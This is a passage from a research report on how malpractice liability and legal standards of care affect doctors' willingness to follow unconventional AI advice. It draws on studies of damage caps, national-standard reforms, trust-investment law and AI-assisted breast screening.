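Unconventional advice from an AI system is sometimes to do less than usual, such as skipping a scan that most doctors would order. A doctor who follows that advice takes the legal risk. The nearest evidence on how she will respond is the military study of inpatients, in which doctors whose patients could not sue ordered 22 per cent fewer tests, with no measured harm. Fear of liability had apparently led doctors to order tests that did little good, and it gives them the same reason to reject an AI system's advice to omit one. However, the doctors in the study were acting without software, and a recommendation in the patient's file might make some doctors feel safer about omitting a test.

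The caesarean studies are a closer comparison when the advice is to do something riskier than usual. They show that liability can deter doctors from performing a procedure, but the procedures it prevented were of doubtful value. Neither group of studies includes a case of a doctor rejecting correct, unconventional advice.

Damage caps cannot fill that gap, because they reduce the penalty for every kind of negligence at once. In the earlier model, a cap lowers both L, the pressure on a doctor whose unconventional treatment fails, and M, the pressure on one who wrongly rejects the system's advice. If a cap halves both, its effect on the doctor's threshold, the confidence she needs before she follows unconventional advice, depends on whether L or M was larger before the cap.

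| Pressure before the cap | Threshold before | Threshold after the cap halves L and M |
|---|---|---|
| L = 3b, M = 0 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| L = M, at any level | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| L = b, M = 3b | 0.33 | 0.38 |

In the first row, the cap makes the doctor more willing to accept unconventional advice. Under the model's assumption that her confidence is evenly spread, the share of the possible benefit lost to liability falls from 36 to 18 per cent. In the second row the cap changes nothing, and in the third it makes her slightly more likely to reject the advice. Researchers who find that doctors respond to caps therefore cannot tell whether liability suppresses advice unless they also know how L compares with M.

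Doctors may see less difference in legal risk between following custom and departing from it than the custom rule implies. Kessler cites research which found that whether a patient receives compensation depends more on the severity of the injury than on the doctor's fault. If so, an oncologist whose patient dies on the usual dose is less safe than the rule suggests, and fear of a lawsuit gives her less reason to prefer that dose.

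Hospitals that record how doctors respond to AI advice could help settle this. If a state adopted a cap and its doctors then accepted more unconventional recommendations than similar doctors elsewhere, L was probably the larger penalty. Even then, the cap would not change the legal standard. The oncologist who gives 75 milligrams would still be departing from custom, and only a change in the standard itself, of the kind Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena have studied, could make her choice the proper one.

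## What happens when the law changes which practice counts as proper

A damage cap reduces what a doctor pays for negligence but does not change what counts as negligence. Frakes and Jena (2015), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Healthcare Quality?*, compare a cap to a smaller fine for speeding, and a new standard of care to a new speed limit. A doctor who rejects good AI advice for legal reasons is responding to the standard of care, because she expects a court to judge her by what other doctors do. The closest available test is therefore a reform that many American states adopted in the late twentieth century, which changed whose practice courts used as the standard but left the penalties alone.

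### From local to national standards

Under the traditional *locality rule*, a doctor had to practise as other doctors in the same area did. A patient who sued also had to find a local doctor to testify about local practice, and doctors were often unwilling to testify against their neighbours. By the 1970s many states had made it easier to find a witness by admitting outside experts who knew the local practice, or by widening the comparison to similar communities. But local practice still set the standard. Washington State's highest court complained in 1967 that a small group of careless doctors could set a local standard lower than the law should allow.

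Courts and legislatures then began to replace the locality rule with a *national-standard rule*, under which courts judge doctors by practice across the country. Judges argued that the old rule had lost its purpose decades earlier, when medical schools standardised their teaching and specialist boards began to certify doctors.

Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, used court decisions and statutes to date each state's change. Fifteen states and the District of Columbia adopted a national standard between 1978 and 1999, and Maryland gave one up. Some of the dates are debatable. Alabama's decision, for example, came from a divided court and did not depend directly on geography. Frakes left out Texas and Hawaii because their law was too unclear, and found that using other plausible dates for the doubtful states did not change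 his results. Nearly all the changes to the rules on who could testify had come earlier, so these reforms mainly changed what doctors had to do.

Treatment varies widely across the United States, so the reform changed the legal position of doctors whose own practice had stayed the same. Before the reform, an obstetrician in a state where caesareans were unusually common could cite local custom to defend operating in a borderline case. Afterwards, the same operation departed from usual national practice.

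### Treatment moved towards the national rate

Frakes studied about 260,000 hospital records a year from 1977 to 2005. He concentrated on childbirth and intensive heart treatment because nearly all of both took place in hospitals, so the records would capture them. For each state and year, he measured the gap between the state's treatment rate and the national rate, as a percentage of the national rate. He then tested whether the gap shrank in states that adopted a national standard, compared with states that did not change their law in the same years.

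The gap between a state's rate and the national rate shrank by 30 to 50 per cent, depending on the treatment or diagnostic procedure, and by about 40 per cent for caesareans. Suppose the national rate is 20 caesareans per 100 births. A 40 per cent reduction in the gap would bring a state that performed 25 down to 23, and a state that performed 15 up to 17.

Frakes tested the caesarean result in several ways:

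- He took the states that had never changed their law, gave them invented reform dates, and repeated this 5,000 times. Only 0.7 per cent of the invented reforms appeared to close the gap by as much as the real ones.
- He left out each reforming state in turn, and the result held every time.
- He checked hospital admissions for heart attacks, strokes, hip fractures and bleeding in the gut, which a change in malpractice law should not affect. On average the gaps in these barely moved, although the separate estimates were imprecise.

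This is good evidence that doctors move towards whatever practice the law treats as proper. It makes suppression more plausible, since a rule that can move treatment towards the national norm can presumably also keep it there. But at least half of each gap remained, so doctors' training, their pay and their colleagues' habits must have preserved much of the local difference.

The comparison with AI advice is loose, because every treatment in the study was already accepted somewhere. A doctor who performed fewer caesareans after the reform was adopting what most American obstetricians did, whereas an oncologist considering 75 milligrams of bevacizumab would not be following a majority practice. The records also end in 2005, long before doctors could consult anything like today's AI systems.

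Frakes found no change in patients' health as treatment converged. That is unsurprising if the procedures doctors added or dropped were mostly borderline, like the additional or forgone caesareans in the studies of damage caps.

Frakes, Frank and Seabury (2015), in *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?*, looked beyond childbirth and heart disease to overall surgery rates in individual counties. They found that these rates also moved towards the national rate after a state adopted a national standard, with a larger effect in rural counties. Overall surgery rates combine many operations, so the result does not show which ones changed.

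The switch to national standards may have made it harder for doctors to adopt AI advice early. Under a strict locality rule, if all the doctors in one city had begun to follow an AI system, they would soon have had a local custom to rely on in court. Under a national standard, they have to persuade a jury that their practice is acceptable by the standards of doctors nationwide, or at least of a respectable minority of them.

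### Learning or fear

Frakes offers two explanations for the convergence. The first is that doctors responded to incentives, because the old treatment had become legally riskier or the new one legally safer. The second is that they responded to information. A ruling that doctors must meet a national standard may draw their attention to what colleagues elsewhere do, and some may conclude that those colleagues are right.

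In the model of the oncologist's choice, information changes q, her belief that the other treatment is better, while incentives change L and M, the penalties for each kind of failure. Only incentives can cause suppression. If doctors in the reforming states had changed their practice only because they learned something, the lesson for AI would be that doctors need better evidence about a system's accuracy, and changes to liability would matter less.

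The rural result fits either explanation. Rural doctors may have known less about practice elsewhere and so had more to learn. Their practice may also have been further from the national norm, in which case the reform exposed them to more legal risk.

*Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena 2014), an earlier version of Frakes and Jena's paper, includes a model that shows how both explanations could work. Suppose a precaution requires 10 units of effort from the doctor and is worth 15 to the patient, but doctors mistakenly believe it is worth only 6. Each doctor expects a net loss of 4 from the precaution, so nobody takes it. Under the custom rule, nobody is negligent for omitting it.

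A damage cap makes no difference to this doctor, because she faced no penalty anyway. If the law begins to require the precaution, she may have to pay the patient 15 in compensation for leaving it out, so she takes it even if she still thinks it a waste. A cap that cut the compensation to 5 would not change her decision, since 5 is more than the 4 she thinks she loses by taking the precaution. Alternatively, the new rule may convince her that the precaution is worth more than 10, and then she takes it willingly.

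The custom rule can still push doctors to do more than usual if they fear that a court will misjudge what is customary. A cap on damages might have some effect because it reduces that fear. *The Surprising Relevance of Medical Malpractice Law* (Frakes, 2015) uses the same reasoning to explain why most researchers have found only a weak link between malpractice reform and health spending. American doctors already had financial reasons to provide a great deal of care, and a law that defers to their habits adds little to those reasons. Consistent with this, Frakes found that malpractice pressure affected spending more where managed-care insurance had weakened the financial reward for extra treatment.

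### A higher standard raised quality, but a lower one did not reduce it

Caesarean rates can be too high or too low, so a study of treatment rates cannot easily show whether the law improved care. Frakes and Jena therefore used measures for which lower is clearly better. They looked at deaths in hospital from conditions such as heart attacks and strokes, and at hospital stays that good earlier care should have prevented, such as those for a ruptured appendix. They also counted severe tears during childbirth and preventable complications of delivery, such as excessive bleeding.

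The researchers separated states that started with worse results than the national average from states that started with better ones. The move to a national standard raised what the law required of doctors in the first group and arguably lowered it in the second. The table gives the estimated changes from the 2015 version, before the researchers added further controls, and the effect of capping damages for pain and suffering.

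| Measure (lower is better) | After the legal standard rose | After the legal standard fell | After a damage cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital from selected conditions | −7.6% | +5.2% | +0.8% |
| Avoidable hospital stays | −54.5% | −1.1% | −0.5% |
| Severe tears in childbirth | −39.6% | +5.0% | −7.8% |
| Preventable complications of delivery | −40.3% | +11.0% | −4.9% |

Frakes and Jena measured changes in logarithms and read them as percentages, which works well for small changes but exaggerates large falls. The reported 54.5 per cent fall is about 42 per cent when converted exactly, and the two falls of around 40 per cent are each about 33 per cent.

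Even so, care improved substantially where the law began to require more. Frakes and Jena estimate that the reform closed about half the gap in severe tears between the lagging states and the country as a whole. The results for avoidable stays and delivery complications held under every set of controls, but those for deaths and tears became statistically uncertain once they allowed each state to follow its own trend over time.

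States with unusually bad results tend to improve whether or not their laws change. Frakes and Jena checked for this and found that the lagging states were not already catching up before the reform. If those states had only been returning to the average, the leading states should also have got worse by similar amounts, and they did not. Most of the changes in the leading states were small enough to be due to chance. The rise in hospital deaths seemed less likely to be chance, but it largely began before the law changed.

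Damage caps had little effect. Deaths had the widest range of plausible harm of any measure in the basic comparison, and even there the data rule out an increase of more than about 7 per cent. Cancer screening rates also hardly changed, though they ought to be sensitive to caps because missed cancers lead to so many lawsuits. Currie and MacLeod had found more preventable complications of delivery after caps, but Frakes and Jena point out that few states changed their caps in the years that study covered.

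The improvement in quality may be consistent with Frakes's earlier finding that patients' health did not change. Frakes and Jena argue that broad health measures, such as overall death rates, depend on poverty, behaviour and much else besides a doctor's care, so they can miss a real improvement in that care. Their study also separated states where the standard rose from states where it fell, whose results could otherwise have partly cancelled each other out.

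### Permission and duty

Care in the leading states did not deteriorate when the law relaxed, as it should have if fear of liability alone had been keeping it good. Frakes and Jena think information is a better explanation. Doctors have a reason to copy colleagues elsewhere when they learn that those colleagues get better results, but not when they learn that the results are worse. Good habits may also outlast the legal pressure that created them, because young doctors learn from the practice around them. Frakes and Jena do not regard the question as settled.

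The asymmetry matters for AI because the law could change in two ways. It could permit doctors to follow unconventional advice, so that neither accepting nor rejecting it counted as negligence. Or it could require them to follow it, as in the "emerging" scheme that Dai and Singh analysed. If the penalty for breaking the rule stays the same, the earlier model shows how confident an oncologist must be under each rule before she follows advice to depart from custom.

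| Legal rule | Penalty equal to b | Penalty of 3b |
|---|---|---|
| Custom: departing is the breach | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Permission: neither choice is a breach | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Duty: rejecting the advice is the breach | 0.33 | 0.20 |

In the model, legal permission is enough to end suppression. Frakes and Jena's results suggest that real doctors may respond less. When the law allowed doctors in the leading states to change their practice, they mostly didn't. An oncologist who has given 15 milligrams for her whole career might keep doing so even after a change in the law meant that giving 75 carried the same legal risk for her.

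That inference is shaky, though. The doctors in the leading states had received permission to give worse care, and few of them can have wanted to. Suppression concerns doctors who believe the AI system is right and hold back only because of the legal risk. Those doctors are waiting for permission, and the study has no equivalent of them. Its results are more relevant to doctors who are unconvinced by the advice, and no theory predicts that permission would change what those doctors do.

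A duty would sway the unconvinced doctors too, but it would also lead them to follow more bad advice. With a penalty of 3b, the oncologist would follow advice that she thought had only a one in five chance of being right. If her beliefs are accurate and evenly spread, a duty harms patients exactly as much as the custom rule did, though now because she accepts too much advice rather than too little.

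The duty in the lagging states worked well because the better practice was easy to identify. Doctors elsewhere already followed it and got better results. It was conventional advice, as this report uses the term, and the law was correcting doctors who had fallen behind the consensus. A court could not identify the right answer as easily if an AI system disagreed with the whole profession.

Frakes describes a possible intermediate case in *The Surprising Relevance of Medical Malpractice Law*. Suppose doctors customarily perform bypass surgery on certain heart patients, although the best evidence shows that the operation is not worth its risks and costs for those patients. If courts based the standard of care on evidence instead of custom, doctors who kept operating would risk lawsuits, and some would stop. Like the competence test in the 2024 restatement, such a rule would protect an oncologist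 who followed unconventional AI advice mainly when good evidence supported the advice.

### What trustees did when the law let them buy shares

In trust law, professionals did want to depart from the practice that courts favoured. A trustee manages money for other people, such as a widow or a child, and may have to repay losses caused by imprudent investments. After share prices crashed in the South Sea Bubble of 1720, English judges settled on a list of proper investments that favoured government bonds and mostly excluded shares. Many American states later adopted their own lists.

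In 1830, Massachusetts's highest court instead told trustees to observe how prudent men managed their own money, and most states adopted this *prudent man rule* in the middle of the twentieth century. Judges made the rule less flexible than it sounds by turning the results of individual cases into general rules about which investments were too speculative. As late as 1959, an influential restatement of trust law treated shares in a company without regular earnings and dividends as presumptively improper, and government bonds as ordinarily safe for the trustee.

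Judges also assessed each investment separately. Suppose a trustee put $10,000 into each of ten companies. One failed completely and the other nine gained 20 per cent, so the trust grew from $100,000 to $108,000. The beneficiaries could still sue over the company that failed. The trustee was in a similar position to the medical innovator described by Parchomovsky and Stein, who is liable for the failures of a method that does more good than harm overall.

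Hindsight made matters worse. A man died in August 1929, two months before the stock market crashed. In 1931 a New Jersey court held that his executors should have sold his shares at once, because it was common knowledge that a crash was "almost sure to occur".

In *The Distorting Effect of the Prudent-Man Laws on Institutional Equity Investments* (1996), the economist Diane Del Guercio compared the shares held by bank managers, who were subject to strict prudence rules, with those held by mutual funds, which had more freedom. Unlike the mutual funds, the banks leaned towards shares that a court would regard as prudent. However, banks and mutual funds serve different customers, so some of the difference could reflect what those customers wanted.

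The legal reform provides a better test. In the late 1980s, states began to adopt the *prudent investor rule*, and every state now has a version of it. Courts applying the rule judge a trustee's portfolio as a whole, by whether its risk and expected return suit the trust. The trustee in the example could therefore defend the investment in the failed company as one part of a sensible portfolio.

In 2007 the law professors Max Schanzenbach and Robert Sitkoff published *Did Reform of Prudent Trust Investment Laws Change Trust Portfolio Allocation?*, which used the different dates at which states adopted the reform as a natural experiment. With data from 1986 to 1997, they found that institutional trustees held about 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points more of their assets in shares after their state changed its law. This accounted for only about 10 to 30 per cent of the increase in trustees' shareholdings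 over the period, but the old law had evidently deterred some trustees from holding more shares.

A follow-up study, *The Prudent Investor Rule and Market Risk* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, 2017), suggests that trustees used their new freedom selectively. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff divided banks by average trust size, on the theory that large trusts can withstand a market fall more easily than small ones. After the reform, shareholdings rose at most banks, but not at the quarter with the smallest trusts. If trustees had been buying shares just because the law had come to favor them, one would expect shareholdings to have risen there too. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff also found signs that trustees sold shares after prices rose, to return portfolios to their planned level of risk. This is evidence against critics' claim that the new rule caused reckless shareholdings before the 2008 financial crisis.

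The trustees responded to a change that looks much like permission, which makes the medical asymmetry less discouraging for doctors who want to follow AI advice. But the new rule also required trustees to diversify unless special circumstances made that unwise, and the studies cannot fully separate the effect of this duty from the effect of the permission.

Trustees also had expert opinion on their side. Financial economists had been arguing for diversified portfolios for years, and other investors bought shares routinely. A trustee who bought shares was doing what most investment experts would have recommended, even though courts did not approve of it. An oncologist who gives five times the usual dose, by contrast, departs from both expert opinion and what courts approve.

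No one knows whether the beneficiaries ended up with better investments, either. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff decline to judge, because experts disagree about how much market risk suits a particular trust. The answer is sometimes clearer in medicine, for instance when a biopsy shows whether the AI system or the doctor read a scan correctly.

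## How often clinicians reject AI advice that was right

Breast screening offers the best record of AI advice that doctors rejected, because a biopsy or later diagnosis shows which reading of the mammogram was correct. In many European programmes, two specialists read each mammogram, and a panel decides whether to recall the woman for more tests in doubtful cases. When AI software is added as another reader, the records show what it flagged, what the panel decided, and which women had cancer. There is less evidence about other kinds of AI advice, and almost none about advice on unusual treatments.

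### Flags that only the software raised

In the ScreenTrustCAD trial in Stockholm, which ran from April 2021 to June 2022, two radiologists and an AI system each read every mammogram independently. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed it. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) reports what the radiologists decided in these discussions for 54,991 women. The last column of the table gives the *positive predictive value* of a recall, the share of recalled women who turned out to have cancer.

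| Who flagged the mammogram | Flagged | Recalled | Cancer among those recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| Both radiologists, but not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

Women flagged by one radiologist were recalled three times as often as women flagged only by the software, yet those recalled after the software's flag were more than six times as likely to have cancer. Women flagged by two radiologists were also recalled more often than women flagged by one radiologist and the software, although recalls prompted by two radiologists found far fewer cancers.

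Murphy, in *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, concludes that radiologists are less likely to trust the software even when it performs better. That may be true, but the 22 per cent cancer rate applies only to the 86 women whose scans worried the panel most, not to the 1,800 whose flags the panel dismissed. If the rate had been the same in both groups, the panel would have missed about 400 cancers, far more than were found in the entire trial.

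The gap between 22 and 3.4 per cent could also arise if the panel held the software and the radiologists to the same standard. For example, a panel might recall every woman whose chance of cancer is at least 3 per cent. Suppose 5 of 100 women flagged by the software have a 22 per cent chance, 14 of 100 flagged by a radiologist have a 3.4 per cent chance, and the rest in both groups have almost none. The panel would then recall 5 women from the first group and 14 from the second, which roughly matches the Stockholm figures.

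Real risks are unlikely to divide so neatly, so the gap is still some evidence of unequal treatment. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*, Dembrower and her co-authors suspected that radiologists relied less on the software than on each other, but accepted that the signs it flagged may have been subtler. The article shows the mammogram of a 55-year-old woman whom the software flagged and two radiologists did not recall. She turned out to have an invasive cancer that had spread to a lymph node. Researchers can't tell from one case how common such errors are, so they have to follow the women whose flags a panel dismissed.

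### Cancers that appeared after a panel overruled the software

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, studied old mammograms from two National Health Service centres in London. They kept the original first reader's decision, replaced the second reader with software built by Google, and asked 22 mammogram readers, working in pairs, to settle the cases that needed a panel. Each case had 39 months of follow-up, long enough to include cancers that caused symptoms between screenings and cancers found at the next routine screening, three years later.

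The pairs overruled the software's recall of 2,307 women who did not have cancer and 93 who did. About 4 per cent of the women whose flags were dismissed had cancer, compared with 22 per cent of the Stockholm women who were recalled. The original screening had found 13 of the 93 cancers, another 28 appeared between screenings, and 52 were found at the next screening.

The table shows the share of cancers that at least one of two readers flagged, and the share left after the panel's decision.

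| When doctors originally found the cancer | Number | Two human readers: flagged → recalled | One human reader and AI: flagged → recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| At that screening | 352 | 100% → 92.6% | 99.1% → 92.3% |
| Between screenings | 136 | 15.4% → 5.9% | 32.4% → 8.8% |
| At the next screening | 235 | 12.8% → 5.5% | 34.0% → 8.1% |

Using the software more than doubled the share of later cancers flagged, but the panels then removed most of that gain. They dropped about three-quarters of the later cancers flagged by the human reader or the software, and nearly three-fifths of those flagged by two human readers. Panels therefore often dismiss correct suspicions about subtle cancers, whoever raises them.

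Warren and her colleagues' figures also imply that the software on its own flagged about 105 of the 371 later cancers, and that the panels overruled 80 of those flags, or about three in four. The panels also overruled 74 per cent of its flags on women without cancer, so on these difficult mammograms they rejected correct and incorrect flags at about the same rate.

These 80 flags are the closest thing in the research to correct, unconventional advice that doctors rejected. Most of the specialists who looked at the mammograms saw no reason for a recall, and the women did have cancer or soon would. But the software was often right to flag a woman and wrong about where the cancer was. Researchers could compare the software's marks with the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 overruled cancers. The software marked only the cancer in 24 cases, the cancer and other areas in 20, one of several cancers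 in 4, and the wrong place in 36. A reader who found nothing in a wrongly marked area and declined to recall the woman was right about that area, even though a recall might have led to an earlier diagnosis.

Some of these cancers may also have been too small to confirm at the time, so a recall might have found nothing. Since the mammograms were years old, no reader could harm a patient or face a lawsuit by deciding wrongly. The study therefore measures overrides of right advice when readers had little reason to fear liability.

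Dutch researchers also concluded that AI recalls first counted as false positives "can ultimately prove clinically relevant", as quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). Their study of 42,236 mammograms included 291 cancers found at screening and another 289 found later, according to AuntMinnie's *AI shows promise as second reader in breast cancer screening*. A hospital that audits rejected advice after a few months will count some correct flags as false alarms and overestimate how often its doctors were right to override the AI.

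### Selective alerts

The share of flags that doctors accept depends heavily on how often the software raises them. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes GEMINI, a study that used the software as an additional reader in a live British service. The researchers set it to be sensitive, and it sent 12.4 per cent of cases for an extra human review. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied a much more selective system in Germany. It classed 1.5 per cent of mammograms as highly suspicious and alerted radiologists only after they had called one of those normal.

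| | Stockholm, flags from AI only | Britain, extra AI flags | Germany, alerts shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags or alerts | 1,886 | 1,345 | 2,233 |
| Led to a recall | 86 (4.6%) | 55 (4.1%) | 541 (24%) |
| Led to a cancer diagnosis | 19 (1.0%) | 11 (0.8%) | 204 (9.1%) |

The German radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts, or 48 per cent, and half of those cases then led to a recall. They had chosen to use the software, so they may have trusted it more than other radiologists would. But a radiologist who sees a handful of well-founded alerts has better reason to take each one seriously. The British results are consistent with this. In a simulation, a higher threshold would have raised 896 flags instead of 1,345 and still caught 10 of the 11 cancers.

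The British radiologists recalled few women, but there is little sign that they were biased against the software. Twenty per cent of the women they recalled after an AI flag had cancer, close to the centre's usual 21.9 per cent. They dismissed over half of the flags after checking the women's earlier mammograms, which the software could not use. Neither the British nor the German figures show how many women whose flags were dismissed later developed cancer.

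In a laboratory experiment in Strasbourg, reported in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists the mammograms of 220 women, with marks made by either software or another radiologist. The four rejected 13 correct cancer marks, all made by the software. In six of those cases they had not been told where the marks came from, so prejudice against AI cannot fully explain the rejections.

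The same radiologists were about twice as likely to correct a mistake made by the software as one made by a colleague. Their extra scrutiny of the software therefore removed errors as well as good advice. Overall, decisions were still slightly less accurate when the software read first than when a colleague did (80.8 per cent against 85.0), because the software had raised more false alarms. The sample contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does, so the rejection rates do not apply to a real clinic.

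### The urgent care clinic at Cedars-Sinai

Outside screening, the most cited evidence comes from a virtual clinic that Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital group, runs with K Health, which built the clinic's AI system. Patients first answer about 25 questions in a chat. The software then suggests a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals, and a doctor sees the patient by video. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, examined 461 visits from June and July 2024. The doctor's decisions matched the software's suggestions in 262 visits and differed in some way in the other 199.

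Experienced doctors rated both sets of recommendations. They rated the software's optimal in 77.1 per cent of visits and the treating doctor's optimal in 67.1 per cent. They rated the software's potentially harmful in 2.8 per cent and the doctor's in 4.6 per cent. The software did better in 20.8 per cent of visits, the doctor in 11.3 per cent, and they tied in the rest. If nearly all the differences in rating came from the 199 visits where the recommendations differed, the software was better in about half of those visits and the doctor in about a quarter.

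There are several reasons to discount these figures. The raters knew which recommendations came from the software. K Health paid for the study, and its employees helped extract the data and carry out the ratings, although researchers from Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai designed it and interpreted the results. The first two raters disagreed so much about 114 of the 199 visits that a third had to join them. The raters read transcripts and never saw the video, which put the doctors at a disadvantage whenever a decision depended on how the patient looked. Nobody followed the patients afterwards. The sample also left out 133 visits in which the software withheld its advice because its confidence was too low.

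An even larger problem is that the doctors had to scroll down to see the software's suggestions, and nobody recorded whether they did. The study therefore cannot show how often doctors overrode good advice, since some may never have seen it. Zeltzer and his colleagues argue that this also makes their estimate of the software's potential conservative, because doctors who read the advice might have made better decisions.

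Most of the software's advantage came from doing what the profession already recommends. The raters' most common reasons for judging it better were that the doctor had omitted a suitable test or treated without one, departed from clinical guidelines, or not sent the patient for an in-person examination. For example, doctors had prescribed antibiotics for viral infections and skipped urine cultures for patients with repeated urinary infections. Urinary complaints made up about a fifth of the visits but accounted for roughly two-thirds of the software's net lead.

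The rating scale favoured conventional advice because it defined optimal care as an appropriate diagnosis and management that followed guidelines. Raters could allow for a patient's circumstances, but a recommendation that most doctors would reject had little chance of a top score. So even if every doctor had read and rejected the advice, the study would contain few examples of suppression.

### Supervised AI against AI alone

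Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026) that if doctors reject good AI advice often enough, patients might do better with no doctor reviewing it. They predict that AI could be ready to work alone in some clinical tasks by 2030. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) gives the fullest account of their evidence.

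Their main support is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining the two improved results when people alone did better than the AI, but when the AI alone did better, the combination did worse than the AI. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies likewise found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. The pattern makes sense if people cannot tell when they are right to disagree with a better system, as the London panels could not with the later cancers.

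Much of the essay's other evidence compares AI with unaided doctors. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9 per cent of a subset of 302. In another, a Microsoft system reached the right answer about four times as often as doctors in 56 difficult cases, but the doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. These studies show that AI can be better at a task, but they did not test what happens when a doctor with ordinary resources checks its work.

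The large screening trials do not settle that either, because they usually compare doctors who have AI with doctors who do not. In the randomised MASAI trial, whose full results ecancer reported in 2026, radiologists with AI support found 81 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 74 per cent for those without it. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common in the group with AI support. The trial had no group in which AI worked alone.

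ScreenTrustCAD comes closer to a comparison. According to Healthcare in Europe, the software with one radiologist found 261 cancers, two radiologists found 250, and the software alone found 246. Adding a radiologist to the software found 15 more cancers but led to 695 more recalls (1,556 instead of 861). Even the "AI alone" result depended on people, because radiologists discussed every flag before recalling anyone. If they dismissed a cancer that the software had flagged, it would have counted as missed, so the trial may understate how many cancers the software could find without them.

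Eisemann and colleagues estimated what would have happened in Germany if no radiologist had read the 57 per cent of mammograms that the software labelled normal. Radiologists had recalled 1,905 women from that group in the AI-supported arm and found 20 cancers. Without those readings, the programme would still have detected 16.7 per cent more cancers than screening without AI, compared with 17.6 per cent more when radiologists read everything. It would also have recalled 15 per cent fewer women, instead of 2.5 per cent fewer. Human review of these mammograms therefore found a few more cancers but caused many false alarms. Radiologists would still have read all the other mammograms, so the estimate supports dividing the work between radiologists and software rather than removing radiologists.

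Supervision has a better record in the London study. Without the panels, a policy of recalling every woman flagged by either the first reader or the software would have caught 65.4 per cent of all the cancers, including the later ones, instead of 49.2 per cent. But it would also have recalled nearly 12 per cent of women without cancer, instead of about 3 per cent. The panels therefore missed about 117 cancers that this policy would have caught, and spared about 3,900 women an unnecessary recall. Whether that counts as worse care depends on how the harm of a late diagnosis compares with that of a false alarm. The software alone might have done better than this policy, since the first reader added false alarms of their own. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes a companion study in which Google's system detected 9.33 cancers per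 1,000 women, against 7.54 for the first human reader, without losing specificity.

Three of the essay's four authors have a commercial interest in the answer. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* points out that Emanuel is a venture partner at the health-care investor Oak HC/FT, and that Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI primary-care company that would benefit from looser rules on human supervision. Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The meta-analysis and the screening trials do not depend on these interests, but the choice of studies to emphasise might.

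The physician Sumant Ranji raises a more substantial objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. He argues that most of the essay's evidence is about steps in care, such as choosing a test or following a guideline, and that decades of work on hospital quality have shown that improving these steps does not always make patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics in which AI support improved doctors' written diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The trial suggests that high ratings like those at Cedars-Sinai may not mean healthier patients, but it tested AI that assisted doctors, so it is not evidence that autonomous AI would fail.

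John Whyte of the American Medical Association objected to the essay's idea of medicine, telling Axios that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. The oncologist Vinay Prasad was more sympathetic and called the central claim "absolutely possible", while noting how angry other doctors were. The essay acknowledges that most of the evidence comes from simulations. It also says that existing liability rules make it hard to test AI alone on real patients, which limits the evidence on whether supervision helps.

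### Treatment advice that departs from usual practice

None of the advice discussed so far is as unusual as giving five times the normal dose. One of the best real examples of unconventional treatment concerns septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. Doctors usually start with the drug norepinephrine and may add a second, vasopressin, if that is not enough, but they disagree about when to add it.

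In 2025 Kalimouttou and colleagues published a study in JAMA that used reinforcement learning to find the best moment to start vasopressin. They trained their software on hourly hospital records of patients' condition, treatment and survival to identify which decisions tended to precede the best results. Under the resulting rule, 87 per cent of patients in the main validation data would have received vasopressin, whereas doctors had given it to 31 per cent. Patients would also have started the drug while on a lower dose of norepinephrine than doctors usually waited for. Those whose treatment happened to match the rule were less likely to die in hospital.

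This advice is unconventional in that, for most patients, it recommends a drug their doctors chose not to give. But it is much less extreme than the bevacizumab example, because vasopressin is a familiar treatment for septic shock and a doctor who started it early could probably find respectable colleagues who do the same.

Nobody knows whether the rule is right, because patients whose treatment matched it may have differed from the others in ways that the researchers could not adjust for. Doctors decide when to give vasopressin partly from what they see at the bedside, and some of that is never recorded. A randomised trial could settle the question by assigning some patients to treatment under the rule.

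The researchers applied the rule to patients whose treatment was already over, so no doctor had the chance to accept or reject its advice. To measure how often doctors reject correct advice, a hospital would have to show them the recommendation during treatment, record whether they read it and what they did, and have good evidence from elsewhere that following it saves lives.

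## Separating liability from other reasons for rejecting AI advice

A record of rejected AI advice does not show why the doctor rejected it. In the earlier model, liability raises the threshold for following unconventional advice. Distrust of the software, or a mistake in weighing its evidence, instead lowers q, the doctor's belief that the advice is right. Only a refusal caused by the higher threshold can count as suppression. Researchers have tested several of the other causes more directly than they have tested liability.

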